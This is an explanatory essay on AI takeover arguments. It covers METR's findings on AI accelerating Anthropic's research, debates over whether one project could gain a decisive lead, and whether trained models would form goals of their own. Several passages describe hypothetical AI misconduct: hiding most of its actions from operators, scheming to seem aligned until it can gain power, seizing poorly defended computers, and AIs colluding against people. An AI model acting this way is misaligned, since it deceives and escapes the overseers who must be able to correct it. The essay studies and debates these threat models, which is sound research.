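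METR reviewed both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its review of the previous risk report, from February, METR (2026) had argued that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

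Shortly before METR published its November assessment, Anthropic amended the filing for its share sale to warn that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thinks it already has. It is arguable whether the definition counts only the part of the speedup that comes from AI. If it does, METR's central estimates give about 1.7 years of progress in one year, slightly short of the threshold of two. The uncertainty in these estimates is much larger than that gap, so Anthropic could be well past the threshold or still some distance from it.

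### Why staff report much larger gains

People who work at Anthropic describe a far bigger change than the capability index shows.

| Measure at Anthropic | Latest figure | What it fails to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Limits that affect the whole company |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | The quality of the code, and work other than coding |
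| Growth in the capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Progress on tasks that are hard to check |

The twelvefold figure comes mainly from informal Slack polls of people using the company's best internal model. It is about double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

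Even people who try hard to estimate how much AI speeds up their work can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The models are much better now, and newer measurements can instead underestimate the speedup. METR (2026) warned that the estimate from its later developer study was probably too low, because some developers who expected a lot from AI had stayed out of the study or held back the tasks where they thought AI would help most. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have affected who took part. Good experiments become harder to run as people become less willing to work without AI, which is one reason researchers still rely on surveys.

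The code figure is more objective but measures only quantity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Models can write long-winded code, and engineers may now build things they would not have bothered with before.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate what the increase implies for a researcher's total output. Assuming that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. Output can grow less than the amount of code does; if it rose with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times the code would mean twice the output. Kwa (2026) notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His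 conclusion also depends on his assumption about the quality of the code, which Anthropic's own warning calls into question.

The word "productivity" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding test of the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff had reported. If the claim is literally true, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping AI and giving it up in return for having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, writing and thinking. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely. An engineer who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the time could honestly report a fourfold gain but fall far short of this standard.

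Even if every researcher really became twelve times as productive, the company's pace might only double, because the researchers share a limited supply of chips and their experiments take time. Under the formula for research effort in the previous section, if the elasticity between researchers and compute is 0.5 and the supply of compute stays fixed, twelve times as much research labour produces only about 1.85 times as much research effort. The match with METR's 1.9 is a coincidence, since nobody knows the true elasticity and Anthropic's compute has been growing. But the calculation shows that the polls and the index need not contradict each other.

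If ideas are getting harder to find, some of the extra effort is needed to maintain the old rate of progress, and only the rest increases it.

### How strong the loop is

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes this last point central to his case against an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, written in September 2026 before METR's assessment appeared, Naam (2026) accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself. But he saw no sign that the rate of progress had kept climbing, and he argued that just maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources. He calculated that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself without outside help. He still expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and said he could be wrong because forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

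METR's assessment weakens Naam's claim about the rate. He did not have the scores of Anthropic's newest internal models, which make the acceleration hard to dismiss as a single jump. The lower ratio of 1.4 across all developers is closer to what he described. His claim about the strength of the loop is harder to test. Rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues put the loop less than a factor of two below the self-sustaining level, a much smaller gap than Naam's, but those figures depend on the fourfold productivity gain that Redwood's author and others doubt.

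Zvi places the doubling several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The scenario's progress multiplier covers only algorithms, while METR measured overall improvement, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The scenario assumes that compute supplies half of normal progress, so overall progress at 1.9 times the old rate would require algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast. That is close to the multiplier of 3 that OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. Counting only the part of the speedup that METR credits to AI gives a multiplier of about 2.4, which is roughly on schedule. METR's wider range, from 1.3 to 3, corresponds to multipliers from 1.6 to 5, so real progress could be behind the scenario or well ahead of it.

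Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, considers METR's assessment good evidence of "weak recursion" but sees almost no evidence of "strong recursion". In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he describes weak recursion as using a technology as a key input in making more and better versions of it, as when ironworkers used iron tools to make more iron and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. The improvement METR found is on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify them, following goals that managers have set.

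This distinction matters for control because people who choose the research goals and judge the results have chances to notice that something is wrong. It matters less for speed, since the growth law requires only that better AI leads to more research effort. Ball himself thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than anyone has yet seen. The boundary may also be gradual, as in *AI 2027*, where no single day separates the two kinds of recursion.

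Ball's other objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also needs inference compute, which it uses to run finished models. Its agents use inference compute to write code, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results, and the leading companies have expanded this use enormously since METR's comparison period. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI were also sceptical. The sceptics complained about a lack of empirical rigour, much of it caused by the redactions, and pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

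This doesn't refute METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration, since the agents do the work no matter who pays for their chips. But it affects what we can infer about the future. An explosion driven by software alone would have to continue on a fixed number of chips, whereas Anthropic's supply of chips was growing quickly during its acceleration. If the company could no longer afford to keep adding agents, the acceleration might stop even if its models remained just as good at research.

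The takeover argument first assumes that AI can do AI research. The evidence for this is now strong for well-defined work under human direction, but much weaker for choosing which questions are worth asking. The second and third assumptions concern returns and bottlenecks. For these, one doubling of the rate is not enough to tell whether the loop will keep speeding up or has settled at a faster pace. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration. A second increase in the rate would be the most useful evidence, especially if inference compute was growing no faster than before.

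The remaining assumptions need other kinds of evidence. METR studied the internal records of only one company, Anthropic, so its findings cannot show whether Anthropic is getting further ahead of its rivals. METR also measured what Anthropic's models can do, but not what goals they would pursue or whether they could take resources from people who resisted.

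## Whether one project would pull ahead of all others

An AI could become far more capable than its makers while other companies have AIs that are just as capable. In the takeover that Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe, one project gets so far ahead that neither its rivals nor any government can stop it or its AI. Without such a lead, an AI that tried to seize control would face other AIs that could notice what it was doing, and their owners would have reasons to use them against it.

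### Why a short lead might be enough

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes the case for one project pulling ahead of all others. Grace (2014) summarises the chapter for her reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. His argument relies on two terms. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency holds supreme power. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton but might choose not to.

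Bostrom compares the usual gap between competitors with the length of the takeoff. In the technology races he looked at, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If the takeoff lasts for decades, a project one year behind has nearly the same technology as the leader throughout. If it lasts for days, the leader may have a superintelligence before anyone else's takeoff has begun. Even when two takeoffs overlap, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, if progress keeps accelerating.

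The gap also depends on how quickly ideas spread and on what governments do. Bostrom expects large powers to want control of the leading project if they see an intelligence explosion coming. They could easily find a big project, but they might miss a small one designed to be secret from the start. Officials might also fail to understand what they had found.

Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence with a decisive lead would be more likely to use it than a human group would, partly because people are averse to risk. A reader in the discussion below Grace's summary applies this to the United States after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. A government would probably refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might accept it. Another reader doubts that the American lead was decisive enough to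 win a war, since the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry.

Grace points out that an AI can be extremely capable without giving anyone such an advantage. The copies of one AI might together achieve more than all of humanity. But if a company has sold them to thousands of customers, they serve thousands of different purposes, as new technologies usually do. Her point assumes that the copies do what their owners want, since copies that shared a goal of their own could still act together.

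### What six months are worth

Suppose a second project repeats everything the leader does, six months later. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Suppose instead that the leader's capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is the date when the curve reaches infinity. One month before T, the leader's capability is 12. The follower is seven months from the date when its own curve reaches infinity, so its capability is about 1.7. The leader is then 7 times as capable, although the follower is still six months behind.

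| Time left until T | Leader's advantage if capability doubles yearly | Leader's advantage if it grows as 1/(T − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 1.4 times | 7 times |
| 1 week | 1.4 times | 27 times |

A large advantage doesn't require growth that goes to infinity. If growth settled into the faster exponential that Ord expects, and capability doubled every month, a project with a six-month lead would be 64 times as capable as its rival for as long as that pace lasted. If capability here means efficiency, a leader with a 1.4-fold advantage could run 40% more AI researchers on the same chips. A rival could make up for this by buying 40% more chips, but it could hardly buy 64 times as many to make up for a 64-fold advantage.

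By a rough calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half after AI takes over all AI research. This assumes that returns to research stay as high as recent estimates suggest and that no other bottleneck appears. Six months at that speed would bring five years of progress at today's pace.

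Nobody knows how large an advantage would have to be to count as decisive. The example also assumes that the follower gets nothing from the leader, whether by copying its methods, hiring its staff, stealing its models or buying its products. Robin Hanson thought this assumption was the least realistic part of Yudkowsky's scenario.

### One team against the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the question in 2008 on a blog they shared. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly becoming much more capable by improving itself.

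Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor who receives a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has identified a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them and keep the best results to itself. It expects its costs to eventually fall so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

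The closest real case Robin Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email, decades before most people used any of them. Engelbart understood the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, earlier and in more detail than almost anyone. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

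Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have made much difference. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. One team cannot produce all of these, so it does better by trading with everyone else. Grace quotes Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, as saying that he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered far more.

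Hanson listed conditions that put the best competitor far ahead of the rest. A lead grows when success depends on a few crucial choices, when past wins make future wins easier, or when someone can seize and defend a valuable resource with little effort. It shrinks when competitors buy inputs from one another, share standards or learn one another's secrets. The first successful form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals. The gains from farming and industry spread more widely, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He expected AI to be more like farming and industry.

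Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson's conditions mattered but added another, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his staff write and share information but left the brains that did the inventing unchanged, whereas an AI could redesign itself. Yudkowsky thought the speed of this feedback explained why human brains had come to dominate the planet and Engelbart's team had not. A self-improving AI might also take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

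Hanson replied that this was a new and untested theory, whereas he was relying on established research about innovation. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had explained why growth might speed up, but not yet why one competitor would get most of it. If every project could improve itself equally fast, growth could speed up without any one of them pulling ahead.

The history of language models supports part of each view. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they could explain to the transformer and a better rule for dividing a training budget, so a few insights can matter enormously, as Yudkowsky expected. But Google and its subsidiary DeepMind published these two advances, and their competitors used them too. Neither company gained a lasting lead, as Hanson's conditions would predict when information leaks so freely. Companies that keep such discoveries secret might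 gain one.

### When trade beats working alone

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* turns part of Hanson's case into a simple model. Hoffman argues that self-improvement produces a single winner only if it is the fastest way for an AI to improve. If an AI can improve faster by trading with the rest of the world, its progress depends on everyone else's.

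In his model, an AI's intelligence depends on its software, S, and its hardware, H. The AI can write better software for itself, but it has to buy hardware, so it divides its effort between working on its own code and earning money. If intelligence rises with S^α H^β, the best share of effort to put into its own code is

α / (α + β)

When software and hardware matter equally, the AI should spend half its effort on outside work. If hardware matters three times as much as software, it should spend three quarters. The share doesn't change when hardware becomes cheaper or when economic growth raises the pay for the AI's work.

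If projects also sell or license their software, anyone with enough money can assemble a leading AI, and a single winner becomes unlikely. If each project keeps its software secret, the leader could at some point be well ahead of its nearest rival. Hoffman also considers a project that borrows money for hardware. With enough credit, its AI can put all its effort into self-improvement while investors pay for the chips. AI companies today depend heavily on investors' money, which lets them do more research than their sales would support, but they still have to buy chips and electricity from other companies.

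In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, Paul Christiano says that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so it gains more by selling or leasing the technology than by hiding it. He estimates that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He adds in the discussion that even then it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that after a thousandfold gain it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

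One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can steal from it or overpower the armies that matter. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than to let the company steal from them. But he saw one realistic path to a decisive lead, in which AI research suddenly became far more valuable than other resources and a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely because it would require almost everybody else to be surprised.

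James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas went further in a 2026 *Science* article, claiming that an intelligence explosion would be plural and social, rather than the work of the lone AI in the classic story. But a plural explosion could still be very unequal, because a single company may run hundreds of thousands of AIs that trade ideas with each other and share very little with anyone outside.

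### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Christiano returned to the subject in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Scott Alexander describes him as taking over Hanson's side of the argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be human brains copied into computers, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

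Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse. That AI would already have transformed the economy and military power, so whoever builds the more powerful AI would compete against people who have the earlier one, rather than face a world like that of 2018.

He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is relative here, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

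The comment in *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, which appears to be Christiano's own, applies the test to a case where AI can replace human labour. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as humans to producing three times as much. AI produced almost nothing four years before that period began, so its growth nearly doubled the economy in those four years. Ordinary human growth supplies the rest, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as humans. With human output growing at 3% a year, the economy has grown only about 1.7-fold over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. The comment raises the probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

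Yudkowsky argued that a small improvement in an AI's ability could produce a completely different outcome. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to behave well because they would catch it if it didn't, but a version that can hide everything no longer has that reason. He also expected regulation and habit to keep early AI out of much of the economy. Self-driving cars, for example, have no effect on output until officials allow them on the road. He therefore thought world output might grow at an ordinary rate until an AI suddenly took control.

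This is a serious problem for using economic output as a warning sign, but it gives weaker support to the claim that one project would be far ahead. An AI that hardly affects the economy could still be roughly as good as its rivals' AIs. Yudkowsky's argument also requires one project to make the last improvement well before the others do.

### A lead that shrinks as progress speeds up

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argued that a slow takeoff could still give someone a decisive lead. He took Christiano's suggestion that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could probably have conquered them. Iron steamships made the best wooden fleets obsolete within about a decade. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be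 enough, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

He expected a company to keep secrets better than a country could. Spies and entrepreneurs had carried Britain's early industrial methods abroad, but they had decades to do so and an entire economy to learn from. During the takeoff, a rival would have only a few years or months to learn the secrets of a single company.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later said that in his earlier argument he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If the field produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 50 that nobody else knows, its rivals need six months to catch up. If the field then becomes ten times as fast and the leader still has only 50 secret ideas, its rivals need about 18 days. The leader would need 500 secret ideas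 to stay six months ahead.

He compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens when each project relies on its own discoveries, as in the earlier example of a six-month lag. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

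Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. What matters most is how much of the leader's progress is private. He thinks that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage, but he gives no calculation for the 30% figure.

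Kokotajlo also found that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo pictured a company gaining control of the United States government through lobbying and activism with the help of advanced AI, not through war, and most likely after its own AIs had taken over the company. A modest lead over other AI companies might be enough for that. He had also become more worried about powerful AIs from different projects joining together against people, which would not require any one project to lead.

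*AI 2027* shows how much a short lead can matter when progress is fast. Algorithms are improving 50 times faster than usual when the committee votes, so DeepCent's two-month lag equals about eight years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate. Yet in the race ending, neither DeepCent's AI nor its rival's wins outright.

### The leads that exist now

In his early writing, Yudkowsky expected a small team with modest hardware might be enough to build a seed AI. Bostrom also thought a successful project might be quite small, if most of the necessary insights were already public and the project only had to combine them. So far, however, advanced AI has required enormous resources. Chan and colleagues say the leading AI companies are spending more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Each company employs thousands of researchers.

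This makes a surprise from an unknown group less likely, because data centres are hard to hide and only a few companies can afford to compete. But it also means that a leap much smaller than Christiano's 10,000-fold one could be enough. A company with a budget of 100 billion dollars would need to become only 100 times as productive to operate on the same scale as his billion-dollar team after its leap. An AI that learned to do more with less hardware could bring small teams back into the race, but it would probably make the large companies stronger too, since they could run many more copies.

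The public evidence doesn't show one company steadily increasing its lead over the others. Several developers have held the top scores on public tests at different times, and models whose weights anyone can download have kept improving, though they still trail the best models. The time rivals take to match a company's result would be a good measure of its lead if the best models always reached the public quickly.

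But companies use their best models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. A comparison of released models would miss the three internal Anthropic models in METR's assessment and any similar models at OpenAI or Google, so the true gap between the companies could be larger or smaller than it looks. The lag of open models has the same problem, since it is measured against released models.

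METR's figures don't settle whether one project would pull ahead. Suppose two companies start level and at the same pace. One then speeds up to 1.9 times that pace (METR's figure for Anthropic) and the other to 1.4 times (METR's figure for all developers together). After a year, the slower company is only about four months behind. The real difference may be smaller if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, as METR suspects.

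Secrecy may be growing more important than these rates suggest. If the details that Anthropic removed from METR's report could help its rivals go faster, then Anthropic has important private methods, as Kokotajlo's revised argument requires. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't judge how many of these methods competitors have already found themselves. Staff moves, spying and published research all reduce the share of methods that stays private.

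Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who feared this could threaten or attack the state first. They also think the spread of AI to many actors could help preserve existing checks on power. Because much of AI research could become automated without outsiders noticing, they want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report regularly to governments and independent auditors on how fast their AI is improving and how much of the research it does. If several companies reported the same measures, including those for unreleased models, a government could see whether one company was pulling ahead of the others.

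## Whether a coding or predictive model would act on goals of its own

A system far ahead of every rival could still do exactly what its makers want, but the fifth assumption in the takeover argument is that it would pursue something else. This assumption seems odd at first for present-day models, because it isn't obvious how a system that starts out predicting text could come to have goals of its own.

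For this argument, a system has a goal if it keeps choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome and finds another way when something blocks the first. It need not have feelings. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 16*, Grace's notes on part of chapter 10 of Bostrom's book, one reader says that people could describe any process as having a goal, even a nuclear explosion. Another replies that a bomb does not adapt its plans, and that goals without such planning are not the kind to worry about.

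### Tools that only advise

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors. One of his main objections was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes the route can ask for another. Tricking the user would not help the program do this. As he described them, both tools and agents first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then describes that action and its likely effects to a person, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could usually keep calculating an action separate from carrying it out, so even a very capable AI could run as a tool.

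Karnofsky did not accept that a self-improving AI would have to be an agent. He argued that a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds, or until it reached a chosen level of ability, and become a better tool. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, and leave the collecting to people. He favored tools partly because he had little faith in the safety of agents. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a proof that an agent's goals were safe, he put the chance that switching it on would lead to disaster above 90%.

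Yudkowsky had already replied briefly to this kind of proposal, arguing that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. Good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, he said, and the AI has to steer its reasoning towards them. Karnofsky found this vague. Ordinary software already runs powerful searches without acting on the results.

Bostrom's reply in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* was more specific. A tool that can solve very hard problems has to search an enormous space of possible solutions, and it will return whatever scores best on the criterion it was given, including solutions its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. He cited an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit looked as though it should not work, but it was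 using the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. People carrying out a superhuman plan for the economy might not notice if it contained a similar trick. Bostrom also worried that a sufficiently powerful program might start planning how to search better, for instance by getting more computing power. It would then be acting like an agent, although nobody had designed it as one.

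Grace's notes suggest a way to avoid part of the problem. A tool meant to increase paperclip production could search for the message to its user that would lead to the most paperclips, but it would then favour persuasive messages, even misleading ones. If it instead searched for the plan that would produce the most paperclips when carried out, how attractive the plan sounded would not affect the choice. The user could still overlook a harmful side effect, but the tool would not have selected the plan for hiding it.

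That seems a good answer to worries about deception. The oscillator is a weaker argument than it first looks, because engineers examined the circuit and found the trick. Grace raises a more practical difficulty. Tools keep a person in every decision, and if people are slow and scarce compared with AI, their employers will be under pressure to remove them from the process. Several readers of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post for discussing the tool proposal, similarly argued that anyone with a very capable tool can turn it into an agent with little extra work.

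### What predicting text requires

For a while, language models looked like Karnofsky's tools. Their abilities also seemed naturally limited, since a model that learns from human writing might only ever imitate humans. Yudkowsky disputed this limit in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), whose title refers to OpenAI's GPT series of language models.

A web page might list some very large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Writing the list is easy, since the writer can choose the primes first and multiply them. But a model predicting the primes from the product would have to factor it, and much of modern cryptography depends on how hard that is. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper only have to report what happened in the laboratory, but a model predicting their results would have to know what was going to happen. Predicting human text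 perfectly would therefore take much more intelligence than humans have.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Training rewards a model for predicting which errors a particular person will make, rather than for being as error-prone as a person. Similarly, an actress can play someone forgetful without being forgetful herself.

Readers of the post objected that this describes the training task, not the resulting model. Training stops long before perfect prediction, and no language model factors very large numbers unaided. The example refutes the claim that human data must limit a model to human level, but it doesn't show that any model will surpass human ability by prediction alone, or that a model has goals. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander objects to the opposite mistake of assuming that a model trained to predict does nothing else. He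 argues that human brains also learn by predicting, in their case sensory input, and that it would confuse levels to conclude that people only predict.

Training on prediction does not give a model goals or rule them out, but it probably gives the model some of what it would need to have them. Much human writing comes from people trying to achieve something, and a model that predicts a negotiator's next sentence well has to represent what the negotiator wants. Later training can draw on that knowledge.

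### Research without a researcher

K. Eric Drexler, whose work on molecular machinery Yudkowsky drew on for his 2008 story, thought AI could automate its own development without producing an agent with goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) called his model Comprehensive AI Services, where a service is a system that performs a bounded task. His standard example is translation, in which the system receives a text, returns a translation, and is then finished. Such a system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still not need to plan for anything beyond the translation.

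AI research, in this model, is a collection of similar tasks. Some services propose network designs, others run training or test the results, and others monitor systems already in use. Developers automate more and more of these tasks until little is left for people to do. The collection as a whole improves itself without any single system doing so. Drexler thought an agent that rewrote itself would be harder to build than the services and would add little to what they could do. He therefore expected the services to come first and to remove most of the reason for building the agent. Basic research could run fast with light supervision, while people kept closer control of the products, which are outside the fast research loop.

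If Drexler is right, an intelligence explosion could happen even if the fifth assumption never comes true. He still warned that services could help criminals or help someone build a dangerous agent, and he wanted more study of when a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent.

Developers have since automated research piece by piece, with people setting the direction, much as Drexler expected. But they mostly used general models instead of narrow services, and they trained those models to work as agents. Gwern Branwen had predicted something like this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents would beat tools on cost, because nobody wants to approve every step, and on intelligence, because a system that can choose its next experiment or calculation learns more than one that waits for instructions.

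This settles the practical half of Karnofsky's question. AI companies went beyond building tools, and a model first trained to predict text can now pursue an objective over many steps and change its approach when something fails. However, a coding agent that works for hours on a bug and then stops has pursued the user's goal, which ended with the task. The takeover scenario requires a goal that persists from one task to the next and that nobody meant to give the agent.

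### Intelligence and good sense

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. On this view, intelligence alone would not lead a superintelligence to conclude that killing everyone is wrong. Bostrom noted that an intelligent social species might feel loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation, while an artificial mind need not care about any of those things.

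*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accepts the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible but accuses writers on AI risk of treating it as a claim about what is likely. The criticism is fair when someone uses the thesis alone to predict disaster, because if any goal can go with any level of intelligence, a highly intelligent system could also have good goals.

Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence of the human sort, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis, that any intelligence can go with any goal, relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end. If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful,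 because the system could reconsider its goal. If it means instrumental intelligence throughout, they doubt that the system would get out of control. On their account the conclusion does not follow in either case, although they think instrumental AI could still do very great damage through bad design or misuse.

The argument is weakest in moving from reconsidering a goal to giving it up. To judge a goal, a system has to apply some standard. If the only standard that motivates it is the goal itself, it will approve of the goal on reflection, just as a person can follow a moral argument and remain unmoved. It is also hard to see why loss of control would require moral reflection when skill at planning, hacking and persuasion might be enough. Müller and Cannon do show that it is not certain a superintelligence would keep its original goal.

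### What training selects

Whether bad goals are likely depends on how models get their goals, and developers cannot write a goal into the weights. Reinforcement learning scores only what a model does, so it strengthens any internal process that produces the right behaviour, whatever goal that process serves. Drexler stressed that reinforcement learning uses rewards to shape a system, and that the finished system does not necessarily seek them.

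In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran straight past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles as well as before, but in training, going right had earned the reward just as reliably as going for the coin. When they placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often.

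Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same mismatch on a much larger scale. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced a species that invented contraception. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that they offer an extended metaphor in place of evidence, and no theory that data could refute. Pope's objection that animals lose most of what they learn when they die also counts against comparing evolution with AI training.

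A more general argument relies on counting possible goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives roughly this form of it. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Here the Xs are unintended goals that fit the training, and the Ys are the few goals the developers intended. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, discussed a version about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims until it can gain power. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, since passing the tests would help it pursue that goal, while far fewer goals would make it actually well behaved.

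Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning gives a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. A large network can get its training examples right and everything else wrong in vastly more ways than it can get both right. If counting these ways were a good guide, trained networks would fail on new examples. They mostly don't, because training does not pick at random from all the networks that fit the examples.

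Suppose, as a made-up example, that one intended goal and 1,000 unintended goals all fit the training. If all are equally likely, the chance of getting the intended goal is about 0.1%. If training is 10,000 times as likely to produce the intended goal as any particular unintended one, the chance is about 91%. The number of goals is the same in both cases, so the answer depends almost entirely on how strongly training favors the intended one, which we cannot learn by counting goals.

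Some people who take scheming seriously concede that the equal-odds version of the counting argument is weak, but they have two better replies. First, networks generalise well today partly because researchers spent decades finding methods that make them do so, and nobody has an equally tested method for goals. Second, developers notice and correct a network that has merely memorised its examples because it does badly on new ones, but a schemer would do well on new examples too. The counting argument is therefore still a reason not to assume that good training scores mean good goals, but it doesn't give a probability that the goals are bad.

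### Behaving well until it no longer pays

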